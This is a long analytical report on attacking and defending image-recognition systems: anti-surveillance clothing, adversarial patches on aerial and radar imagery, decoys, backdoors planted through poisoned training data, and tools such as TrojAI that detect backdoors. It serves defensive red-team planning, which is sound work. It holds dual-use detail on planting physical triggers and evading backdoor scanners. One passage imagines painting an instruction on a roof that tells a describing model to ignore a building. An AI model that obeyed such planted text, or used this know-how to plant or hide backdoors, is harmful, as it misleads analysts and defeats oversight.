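Police in Berlin recently installed the city's first police-run object recognition cameras, near the Kottbusser Tor underground station. In response, the artist Simon Weckert made a shirt with blurry green and pink flowers. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera whose software had drawn a box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared both times Koebler held up the shirt, and came back in between.

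This showed that the shirt could affect one detector repeatedly, with one person standing still in front of one camera. It did not test how often the shirt works or whether it works when someone walks while wearing it. Holding a shirt up keeps it fairly flat and covers much of the body, so a plain shirt might also have lowered the score.

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, is much larger. His software generates a pattern, tests it digitally against detection software, adjusts it and tries again. By August 2026 he had run about 31 million such tests from his home in Kansas City. He told Wilmore the work would have taken about seven years on his own computer, but a machine built with help from a local start-up programme cut that to three months. A private individual with modest support can now search on a scale that earlier researchers would have found difficult.

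The figure of 31 million measures effort, however, and is not a success rate. Searching so many patterns also makes lucky results likely. If each pattern hid a person half the time and the software tested it on 20 pictures, about one in a million would succeed on all 20 by chance, so the search would turn up around 30 apparently perfect patterns. The remedy is to retest the successful patterns on new pictures.

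The project does seem to do this. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobby site's second-hand summary of the project's research, reports that a full-coverage garment succeeded in 148 of 240 simulated trials on people who had played no part in the search. That is 62%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The summary also describes subtracting the result for a plain black garment of the same size, which is good practice and still rare. The 62% appears to be the figure before that subtraction.

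TechSpot reports that the software has produced patterns that can defeat all 11 open-source models Swearingen tested. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten each model separately and was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once", although press accounts can give the impression that one garment beats everything. A street camera may run any of the 11 models, or none of them, so a shirt that beats one offers uncertain protection. According to the hobby site, the 11 include face detectors and face recognition models as well as person detectors.

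Price writes in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* that Swearingen tests against model architectures that commercial products also use. The tested models are therefore reasonable substitutes for the commercial ones, though not exact copies. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but points to significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

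The project's first public test outside simulation took place in August at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, where Swearingen and the motoring channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a licence plate camera. Cluley (2026) reported in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the test had proved that the pattern works.

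In the film of the Yaris, which came out around the beginning of September, the camera still detected the car in its first wrap, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect at all, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). The camera missed the car only after the team had added a heavier covering that would be impractical on the road. Carscoops also says the camera failed to take a photograph, whereas Cluley says it recorded the car. Someone could find the car afterwards only if Cluley's version is right.

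Neither account gives the number of passes or the results for a plain covering of the same size. The demonstration therefore shows that a heavily covered car can escape one camera, but not how much the pattern contributed. A car is in some ways easier to disguise than a person, since its panels do not fold. But each camera's view of it changes as it drives past, and the driver has to be able to see out. A human guard would easily spot the Yaris, which Carscoops thinks would stand out among a million cars.

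### The case for privacy clothing and the case against relying on it

Designers of this clothing mostly want to limit automatic tracking, and many don't object to cameras themselves. Swearingen started his project when he was considering going to a protest and worried that software could list everyone who attended. Weckert is concerned that cameras able to detect a person lying on the ground could lead police to go after homeless people. An advocate in PBS's *What if our clothes could disrupt surveillance cameras* says the distinction between private and public surveillance is disappearing because police increasingly contract with private companies for access to their cameras. Swearingen responds to the worry that criminals will wear his patterns by pointing out that they can already wear masks.

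Yaacov (2026) reports in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* that some supporters value the clothes, even if they fail, as a way to make opposition visible, and that Nick Tidball, co-founder of the fashion brand Vollebak, thinks one celebrity could bring them into the mainstream. Clothing meant for protection should instead avoid attention, and Swearingen wants a scarf so ordinary that the person sitting next to its wearer has no idea what it does.

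Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, likes the idea but worries that it is "mostly security theater". Schneier sees no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and even a tested garment may stop working when the camera's software changes. Older patterns perform poorly against newer detectors, which supports this last point. Schneier's main fear is that people will mistakenly rely on the clothes.

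There are few independent tests of the clothes on sale. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter walked past a popular home security camera in garments from several makers. Every garment from two of the brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, stopped the camera from raising an alert, but the same garments failed against software that estimates a person's pose.

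Buyers may also misunderstand what the clothes are for. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the Italian brand Cap_able has claimed its garments make wearers invisible to facial recognition. But Mozilla Foundation reports that Cap_able tests them with YOLO, which detects people and objects but does not identify faces. A jumper that hides its wearer from YOLO leaves the face uncovered, so a system that searches the whole picture for faces may still find and match it. The face recognition company NtechLab has replied that its technology works anyway, though it has an interest in saying so.

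Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot train their models against them. This is sensible for an attacker, but it also stops outsiders from checking his best results. His crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, and each buyer is supposed to get a garment with a unique pattern. A good result for one shirt may therefore not apply to another. A unique pattern could even make its owner easier to follow, since it would help a system that matches clothing between cameras.

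How much it matters if the shirt fails depends on what the wearer would have done without it. Someone who dislikes being counted in a shopping street loses little. A protester who wears it instead of covering their face, or who would otherwise have stayed at home, could lose a great deal, and might not find out it had failed until the police had gone through the footage.

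## Attacks on the analysis of aerial and satellite images

A patch that fills half of a street camera's picture may cover only a few dozen pixels in a satellite image. Computed patterns are therefore much weaker from above, at least on objects as small as a car, though aircraft and ships have room for larger ones. Radar satellites do not record colour, so attacks on them need different methods.

### The view from above

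An overhead camera views roofs, wings and decks from almost directly above. Objects can point in any direction, so an adversarial pattern has to work at every rotation. Haze reduces contrast, and shadows change with the hour and the season. Many drones and satellites also carry thermal or radar sensors, and patterns printed in ordinary ink have little effect on either.

The biggest difference is the number of pixels. In the sharper commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch two metres wide covers about 7 by 7 pixels (2 / 0.30 = 6.7). Pixels at its edges mix in the colour of the roof, and only five or six in each direction lie wholly inside the patch. If the attacker designed the patch with 256 by 256 pixels, about 38 of them in each direction merge into one, and any fine detail is lost. The patch can still have some effect, because a car covers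 only about 15 by 6 pixels.

Shrestha and colleagues measured in simulation how quickly a two-metre roof patch loses its effect as the camera gets higher. The table gives results for their printable patch, seen from nearly straight above, against a segmentation model they used to compute it. The pixel counts follow from the simulated camera's lens.

| Altitude | Pixels across the patch | Attack success rate |
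|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 | 4% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of at most three vehicles, but the trend is steep. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch would have to be about 14 metres wide to span 47 pixels, the low end of the first row's range. The team designed this patch for a height of about 40 metres, so one designed for a satellite might do somewhat better. Across all altitudes, success also fell as the viewing angle moved away from vertical, from 29% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees.

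Against four detectors, computed patches beat an ordinary decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. The segmentation model missed much of a box truck's plain roof, and placing a grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of cases.

### Patches that hide aircraft

Large aircraft are hard to cover with nets, which makes a small patch more attractive. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) computed patches to hide aircraft from YOLOv2. They rotated the patches through all 360 degrees while computing them, which produced mostly circular patterns. They tested the patches on 850 images.

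The table shows average precision, where 100 means the detector found everything it had found without patches. Patch width is relative to the box around the aircraft.

| Patch | Width | Random colours | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch is the more impressive result, because random colours at that size did almost nothing. On an aircraft 60 metres across, it would be six metres wide and span 20 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. On a 15-metre fighter, it would span only five pixels. Patches also need to be designed for the size at which they are used. The large patch, shrunk to the small size, lowered precision by 24 points compared with random colours, while the patch designed for that size lowered it by 56. A less colourful version,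 meant to attract less attention, was much less effective.

The team pasted the patches into images digitally and expected printed patches to work similarly. Later field trials give reason to doubt that. YOLOv2 is also a very old detector now.

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed pattern with four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft. The attack chooses their positions and colours using only the detector's output. On 407 aircraft, it hid 79% from YOLOv3u, 80% from YOLOv5u and 88% from Faster R-CNN, while patches of random noise hid 3% to 11%. Plain squares should also survive coarse resolution better than fine texture does.

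However, the program fitted the squares to each picture by querying the detector on that same picture. A real attacker has to paint the aircraft before the satellite photographs it, so cannot tune the squares to that picture. In the physical test, YOLOv5u missed all four metal model aircraft that had squares of coloured paper on them, but the camera and viewing angle were fixed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the squares would hide an aircraft seen from a new angle in different sunlight.

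### Printed patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches and filmed three real cars, on a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector and computed the patches using photographs of the same two places. One design was a roof patch the size of an A0 poster. The other was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long, so that a driver could park inside the pattern. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from this trial, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence.

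The roof patch had less effect in the car park. When parked in sunlight, the grey car kept 25% of its normal confidence score on the street and 51% in the car park, while the white car kept 29% and 75%. If the white car normally scores 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it on the street, where its score would fall to 0.26, but report it in the car park, where its score would be 0.68. The extra height may explain the difference, but the camera, the background and the patch also changed.

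Du and colleagues did not film a printed patch of random colours for comparison. In their digital tests on the car park, random colours cut scores by 51%, compared with 88% for the computed patch. Much of the outdoor effect may therefore have come from covering the roof. Simulated weather lowered the computed patch's effect to 77%. Du and colleagues see a real threat to satellite analysis, but a camera 60 metres up records a roof in far more detail than a satellite does.

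Studies disagree about how well patterns placed beside the target work. Adhikari and colleagues found them weak, and the ground strips were less effective than the roof patch in outdoor tests. But Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report strong effects that transferred well between detectors. Patterns on the ground can be larger than the target, which may help, but they stay behind when it moves.

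### Attacks on radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. Metal objects with right angles usually look bright, and paint makes little difference unless it absorbs radar. An attacker therefore has to change the echo with a reflector or a transmitter.

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that send a pulse back towards the radar. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated attacks with such reflectors on and around military vehicles. Earlier work assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, whereas SAIPAS searches for reflector positions that work from many directions. With four reflectors and full access to the model, it made a target recognition model give the wrong label 69.1% of the time, though an analyst would still see that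 something was there. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tried to hide ships from a detector by computing a pattern that darkens them in the image. On 100 test images, the detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9 to 37.2, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%. The attack did better than three earlier kinds of patch, but the comparison favoured it because the team placed the new pattern exactly on the ships and the others at random. The paper also gives no result for simply darkening each ship by the same amount. The attack would require a ship to transmit a jamming signal that combines with its own radar echo to produce the pattern, and the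 team has not built such a transmitter.

It is unclear how subtle a radar attack needs to be. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), radar images contain so little information that attacks on them often need more visible changes than attacks on ordinary photographs. Lemeire and colleagues think visibility matters less, because people find radar images hard to read. But an operator can use simple software to look for unusual bright spots, so relying on human inexperience is risky for an attacker.

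### What RAND judged feasible

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, about 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines which attacks an opponent could really use against the US military. In its scenario, an opponent tries to hide a valuable object from optical cameras, radar and the interception of communications.

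For the optical part, the team drove a Jeep around a remote site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full access to all three detectors, and put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). Even at 100 feet, the software in the published examples detected the Jeep as two objects, so an operator would still have received an alert.

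The study estimates that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft. This is a rough extrapolation, since a longer lens can make up for distance. Shrestha and colleagues' results suggest that a 14-metre patch might sometimes be enough at satellite resolution. That is still too wide for a lorry, but it could fit on a warehouse roof or perhaps a very large aircraft.

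The study also argues that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail against video. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This estimate assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

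The team added simulated one-foot corner reflectors to radar images of vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but did not fall when they were scattered at random. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back up to 56. The table summarises the team's judgements on hiding an object.

| Method | Judgement | Main reason |
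|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a moving vehicle | Not feasible | Too small for a distant camera |
| Very large patch at a fixed site | Possible but impractical | Hard to replace once someone notices it |
| Small corner reflectors | Cheap, but a poor choice | They attract attention, and retraining defeats them |
| Large corner reflectors | Could cover a fixed site | Not mobile |
| Radar transmitter | Might work | Requires accurate tracking of the radar |
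| Hiding in a larger object's radar shadow | Not feasible | The opponent cannot choose the radar's angle |
| Interference from power lines | Somewhat plausible | Only for small, stationary objects near existing lines |
| Radar-absorbing paint | Not feasible | Too expensive for ground objects |

A transmitter could fool both people and software, so the study treats it as an attack on radar in general rather than on AI. It found the same pattern in audio, where slightly slowing a recording did far more to defeat speaker identification than a computed attack did.

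Keeping the model secret gave limited protection in a separate test on small photographs. An attacker with full access to the classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one without access cut it to 18%. However, the attacker could change every pixel and had training data very similar to the classifier's, which made the attack easier than it would be in the field.

The RAND team recommends combining sensors, since a printed patch does not fool radar. But it warns against relying on a simple majority vote among them, and gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The software also changed its classification at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the pedestrian's earlier path each time. A system that kept the path could have used it even while the classification was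 uncertain.

The study concludes that hiding attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. Shrestha and colleagues' results support that conclusion for small vehicles, but it is less certain for large parked aircraft, which the RAND team did not test.

### Decoys and painted shapes

A decoy makes a detector report something that isn't there. The simplest is an aircraft outline painted on the ground, but an inflatable or wooden dummy is more convincing. Both imitate large features that most aircraft detectors have learned to recognise. In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, a 30-metre outline spans 100 pixels, so it remains recognisable after a loss of detail that would make most computed patterns ineffective.

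The table shows what each type of sensor should record. The entries follow from how the sensors work, not from trials.

| Decoy | Optical camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted outline | Right shape, no shadow | Faint outline at most | Almost nothing |
| Inflatable or wooden dummy | Right shape and shadow | No engine heat without a heater | Weak echo without added metal |
| Metal dummy | Right shape and shadow | No engine heat without a heater | Strong echo, perhaps with the wrong details |
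| Computed pattern | Odd markings, no shadow | Faint outline at most | Almost nothing |

Shadows are a useful check. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a tail 12 metres high casts a shadow 12 metres long, or 40 pixels. A painted shadow is right only when the sun is in one position. A detector that has learned mainly from outlines may miss a mismatch, but an analyst who looks closely would probably notice it.

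Computed patterns can also produce false detections, sometimes unintentionally. In Zhang, Qin and Wang's test, false detections rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. That would help an attacker who wants to overwhelm the analysts, but it could draw attention to a ship the attacker is trying to hide.

The RAND team left decoys for future work but pointed out that they can waste analysts' time until the operator starts ignoring the system. One weakness it noted is that the operator can use the false detections as training examples. A successful hiding attack leaves no such examples. But if a dummy is very good, a detector retrained to reject it may start rejecting real aircraft as well.

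### Models that describe images

Multimodal models process images and text together, and can describe an image or answer questions about it. A computed patch can mislead them by changing how they represent the image, much as it does in a detector. Written words in the scene can also mislead them, and require no computation. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, labelled the apple an iPod.

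Shrestha and colleagues computed their roof patches on other models, then tested them on CLIPSeg, which builds on CLIP and outlines whatever the user asks for in words. When they asked for "a car", the printable patch made CLIPSeg miss 43% of the vehicles it had found without a patch, and a patch limited to standard screen colours rather than printable ones made it miss 56%. An ordinary decal of the same size made it miss 33%, so most of the printable patch's effect came from having something on the roof. The wording of a request can matter more than the attack. When they asked for "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg did not outline any vehicle accurately enough to count, even without a patch.

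Simple capital letters must be about seven pixels tall to be readable from above. That is about two metres at 30 centimetres per pixel, or 40 centimetres in drone images at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, and letters of either size are easy to paint on a roof. If an attacker painted "GRAIN STORE" on the roof of a missile shed, a model might describe the building as a farm store. A person might believe the sign too, so the fairest test compares the model with an analyst who sees the same picture. The attacker could also paint an instruction telling the model to ignore the building. An analyst would find that suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction and might not mention it in its written description.

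## Hidden triggers planted in training data or supplied models

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a finished model already has, but an attacker who can influence a model's training can add a new weakness, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the attacker chooses, such as a particular pair of glasses or a painted mark on a roof. The model works normally until the trigger appears, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

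In *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. A backdoor makes the model classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch needs no special design, because the model has learned to respond to it. This should help an attacker who wants to fool an overhead camera, since a plain coloured square a few pixels wide might be enough if the training images showed it at that size, while a computed pattern would lose its fine detail.

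### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, give the example of a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Training then adjusts the model to minimise the sum of two losses:

total loss = Σ *L*(*θ*, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + Σ *L*(*θ*, *x*′ⱼ, *t*)

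- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *L* measures its error on one picture.
- *x*ᵢ is a clean picture and *y*ᵢ is its correct label.
- *x*′ⱼ is a poisoned picture and *t* is the false label that the attacker chose.

A large network can make both sums small because the clean pictures contain no yellow squares, so learning the trigger hardly interferes with learning the normal task. The model therefore scores normally on clean test pictures. After deployment, anyone can cause the error by sticking a yellow square on a stop sign.

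An attacker with a finished model can instead retrain it briefly on poisoned pictures or edit its weights directly, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which calls backdoors "trojans".

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a small number of poisoned photographs. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained face recognition models on 428 clean photographs of ten volunteers and found that poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data was enough. An attacker would have to add 76 photographs to the 428 clean ones to reach 15%, or 143 to reach 25%, which one person with a phone could take in a day.

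However, each volunteer had only about 43 clean photographs in the training set. At 25%, the target's folder would hold more than three times as many poisoned photographs as clean ones, most of them showing other people, which anyone who opened the folder would notice.

A smaller share of poisoned training pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor in a detector. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a clothing pattern as the trigger and varied that share. The last column gives mean average precision (mAP) on clean pictures.

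| Poisoned share | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 56.5 |
| 1% | 58% | 55.2 |
| 2% | 78% | 55.8 |
| 5% | 85% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 86% | 54.9 |
| 50% | 90% | 55.1 |

In a training set of 10,000 pictures, 2% is 200. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points at every level, which a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

### Ordinary accessories as triggers

Most earlier studies had used patterns added to the image file, so Wenger and colleagues tested whether everyday objects could serve as triggers. They photographed the volunteers with seven objects, indoors and outdoors, and trained three models to identify anyone wearing a given object as one chosen volunteer. The table gives the results with 25% of the training data poisoned. The unpoisoned models scored 99% to 100% on clean photographs.

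| Trigger | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

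The sunglasses barely reduced clean accuracy, but the dots and tattoos lowered it by about ten points in some models, even though the paper calls the loss negligible. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious of those models.

Earrings were poor triggers because the models rely most on the middle of the face. When the team digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the trigger worked 99% of the time. Moving sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99% to 81%.

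When the attacker could poison the pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set, sunglasses still succeeded every time, though white tape succeeded only 68% of the time. Models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses also responded to real ones, so the attacker did not need photographs of people wearing them. Blur, compression and noise had little effect on the larger triggers, even at levels that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on clean faces.

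These models chose among a fixed list of people. A watchlist system compares embeddings instead, so the attacker would have to poison the feature extractor. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) mentions a "master key" attack of this kind, but calls backdoors "far from feasible" because attackers usually know little about the target system and cannot change its training data. This objection is fair for someone walking past a camera, but weaker for a supplier's employee or a labelling contractor, who may have that knowledge and access.

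### Shirts, make-up and satellite images

Later researchers used backdoors to hide people from detectors. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the trigger was a T-shirt bought at a market, and the detector drew no box around the person wearing it. The team tested four detectors on 19 real-world videos totaling about 11,800 frames. They report that the effect held up well despite changes in distance, angle, lighting and the folds of the cloth, all of which weaken computed patterns. The backdoor worked both when the attacker supplied the whole model and when the victim retrained a model from the attacker.

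Other work has made the poisoned pictures harder to spot. *TransCAB* (2022) plants a T-shirt backdoor using correctly annotated pictures. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses correctly labelled pictures, so checking the labels would not expose them. These pictures also do not show the trigger, and they differ from the originals by changes too small to see. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses a style of make-up as the trigger, because people readily notice more obvious changes to a face.

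The attacker may not need to add any pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for possible triggers that already appear in public collections such as ImageNet. An attacker who can change the labels could poison the data by relabelling pictures that contain these triggers.

There is less evidence on overhead imagery. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) describes an invisible trigger for satellite images and notes that researchers in the field had rarely studied backdoors. An attacker using such a trigger has to alter the image file after the satellite takes the picture, which someone on the ground cannot do. A painted mark would avoid this problem. In one picture from Reese and colleagues, the trigger sits on a roundabout, where it could pass for public art.

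### Why intelligence services are exposed

An agency that buys a model usually cannot see how the supplier trained it. Public weights are also risky, because an attacker can download a popular model, plant a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name, as Reese and colleagues describe. Retraining the model on the agency's own imagery may not remove the backdoor, since backdoors survived such retraining in one of the earliest studies of them.

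Attackers can also tamper with the training pictures. Large public collections often consist of files on many separate servers, and some of their web domains eventually expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures on it, and developers who still trust the address will download them. Contractors who label the pictures have even more direct access. Insiders are also a risk, and Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model.

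Classified imagery that cleared staff have labelled should be much harder to poison. But a model trained on it may have started from public weights, and so may already contain a backdoor.

As of January 2026, the threat was still largely experimental. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because the scanners miss some backdoors and a state would probably hold back an effective one until it had an important use for it.

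### How to search for a trigger

An agency that has the training data can record where each picture and label came from, compare downloaded files with stored digital fingerprints, and have a second team relabel a random sample. If 1% of the pictures have false labels, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The team may still mistake a false label for an honest error, especially if the attacker only left out the box around a person in a certain shirt. Relabelling would not catch poisoned pictures whose labels are correct.

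Software that looks for poisoned pictures has performed poorly on physical triggers. Wenger and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in a model's internal activity. It found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, but removing them and retraining reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. Such methods assume that a trigger produces unusual activity inside the model, but sunglasses, which are ordinary objects, produced much the same activity as clean faces.

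**Reconstructing the trigger.** Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the model mistake one class for another. It starts with clean pictures and follows the gradient, much as an attacker does when computing a patch. If a very small change works on nearly every picture, the model may have a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion program, flagged 60% of Wenger and colleagues' models that had a dot trigger, 10% of those with a sunglasses trigger, and none of those with a bandana or tattoo trigger.

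Newer methods are better suited to triggers that are real objects. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for finding natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

Testers can sometimes detect a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights, because planting one may change them in recognisable ways. They take many models known to be clean or backdoored and calculate statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of the weights. They then train a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can check a new model quickly and without any images, but it gives only a probability that the model is backdoored and does not identify the trigger.

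### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to develop tools that find backdoors before an agency deploys a model. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and NIST ran the competing tools on models that the tools' developers had not seen. Some triggers were coloured shapes, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of object or in one part of the image. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could delete a box, move it, change its label or add a false one.

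The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a tool gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in three rounds. Different teams produced the scores, so small differences mean little.

| Round | Weight inspection | Trigger inversion |
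|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The August round used one set of pictures and two model designs, which made it easier to learn what a backdoored model's weights look like. The February round was more varied, and another weight-inspection method fell from 0.96 in August to about 0.5 in February, no better than guessing. An agency buying from several suppliers probably faces conditions closer to February's, so trigger inversion looks like the safer choice for detectors.

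Older trigger inversion programs took about 50 hours to scan one detector, but the August round allowed ten minutes. A new program, ODSCAN, met the limit by quickly dropping unpromising combinations of object and false label.

A detector with an AUC of 0.93 would still give a buyer many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a tool flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 models on offer have a backdoor. The tool would flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, nine in ten of the same tool's alarms would have been real.

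The competition was also easier than real use because it gave developers example models to learn from, about 1,000 in early rounds and 121 in the February 2023 round. An agency that has bought a single detector has no such collection. Many tools worked well only on the kind of model their developers had tuned them for, and some were sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained. Weight inspection also became less accurate as models grew larger.

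An attacker who knows about these tools can design a backdoor to evade them. One of the programme's own teams developed GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that gradient-based searches do not find its trigger. The scores in the table therefore do not show how the tools would perform against a state that had prepared for them.

Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search for a trigger may find one of these instead of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them too. A red team should therefore test any trigger a tool reconstructs, even if nobody planted it.

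## Planning the red-team test

A red team cannot try every hat, net, reflector and hidden trigger, so the planner must choose in advance which attacks to try. The planner must also settle what the team may do, because the team needs formal authority for its attacks. That authority is part of the NIST definition of a red team cited in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

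Suppose a security service wants to put a watchlist camera at the pedestrian gate of a government compound. About 3,000 people walk through each day, and the watchlist holds 500 people. When a face scores above the match threshold of 0.50, a guard sees the camera image beside the watchlist photo and has about ten seconds to decide whether to stop the person. The supplier licenses its feature extractor from another company and has not explained how that company trained it.

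### The mission and the worst error

The purpose of the system determines which error matters most. At this gate, a false alert only delays a visitor by a few minutes. The worst error is when both the camera and the guard miss a wanted person, who can then enter the compound. If the gate instead opened automatically for enrolled staff, the worst error would be impersonation, and the team would need to test different attacks.

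The plan should describe the error by its effect on the mission rather than on the model's output. A team told to "lower the similarity score" could cut a volunteer's score from 0.80 to 0.55 and report success, even though the guard would still get an alert.

### The model alone or the whole system

The quickest test feeds altered pictures to the model on a computer. The team can run thousands in an afternoon and repeat any of them exactly. But a real attacker may target another part of the system. SABER, a DARPA programme, is building a red team for military AI. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model". In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identifies eight points where an opponent could attack a system. The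 table applies them to the invented gate.

| Point of attack | Example at the gate |
|---|---|
| Scene, while the system collects training pictures | People walk past repeatedly in misleading accessories |
| Sensor | Somebody shines a bright light into the lens |
| Link from sensor to storage | Somebody alters the video on its way |
| Database | Somebody replaces a listed person's photograph |
| Model | A supplier's employee plants a backdoor |
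| Live feed to the model | Somebody blurs or drops frames |
| Model's answers | Somebody queries the model until they can copy it |
| Scene, during use | A listed person wears computed glasses or a trigger |

Replacing the photograph would let a listed person walk in without any disguise, and a test of the model alone would miss this weakness. However, testing the whole system costs more per trial, and the results can be harder to interpret. If a volunteer gets through, the cause could be the face detector, the match threshold or a tired guard, so the team should save the output of every stage.

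A sensible compromise is to find promising attacks in simulation and then test those at the gate. The team should also test a few that did badly in simulation, since simulated results can be misleading, as they were for some models in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' face-paint trial.

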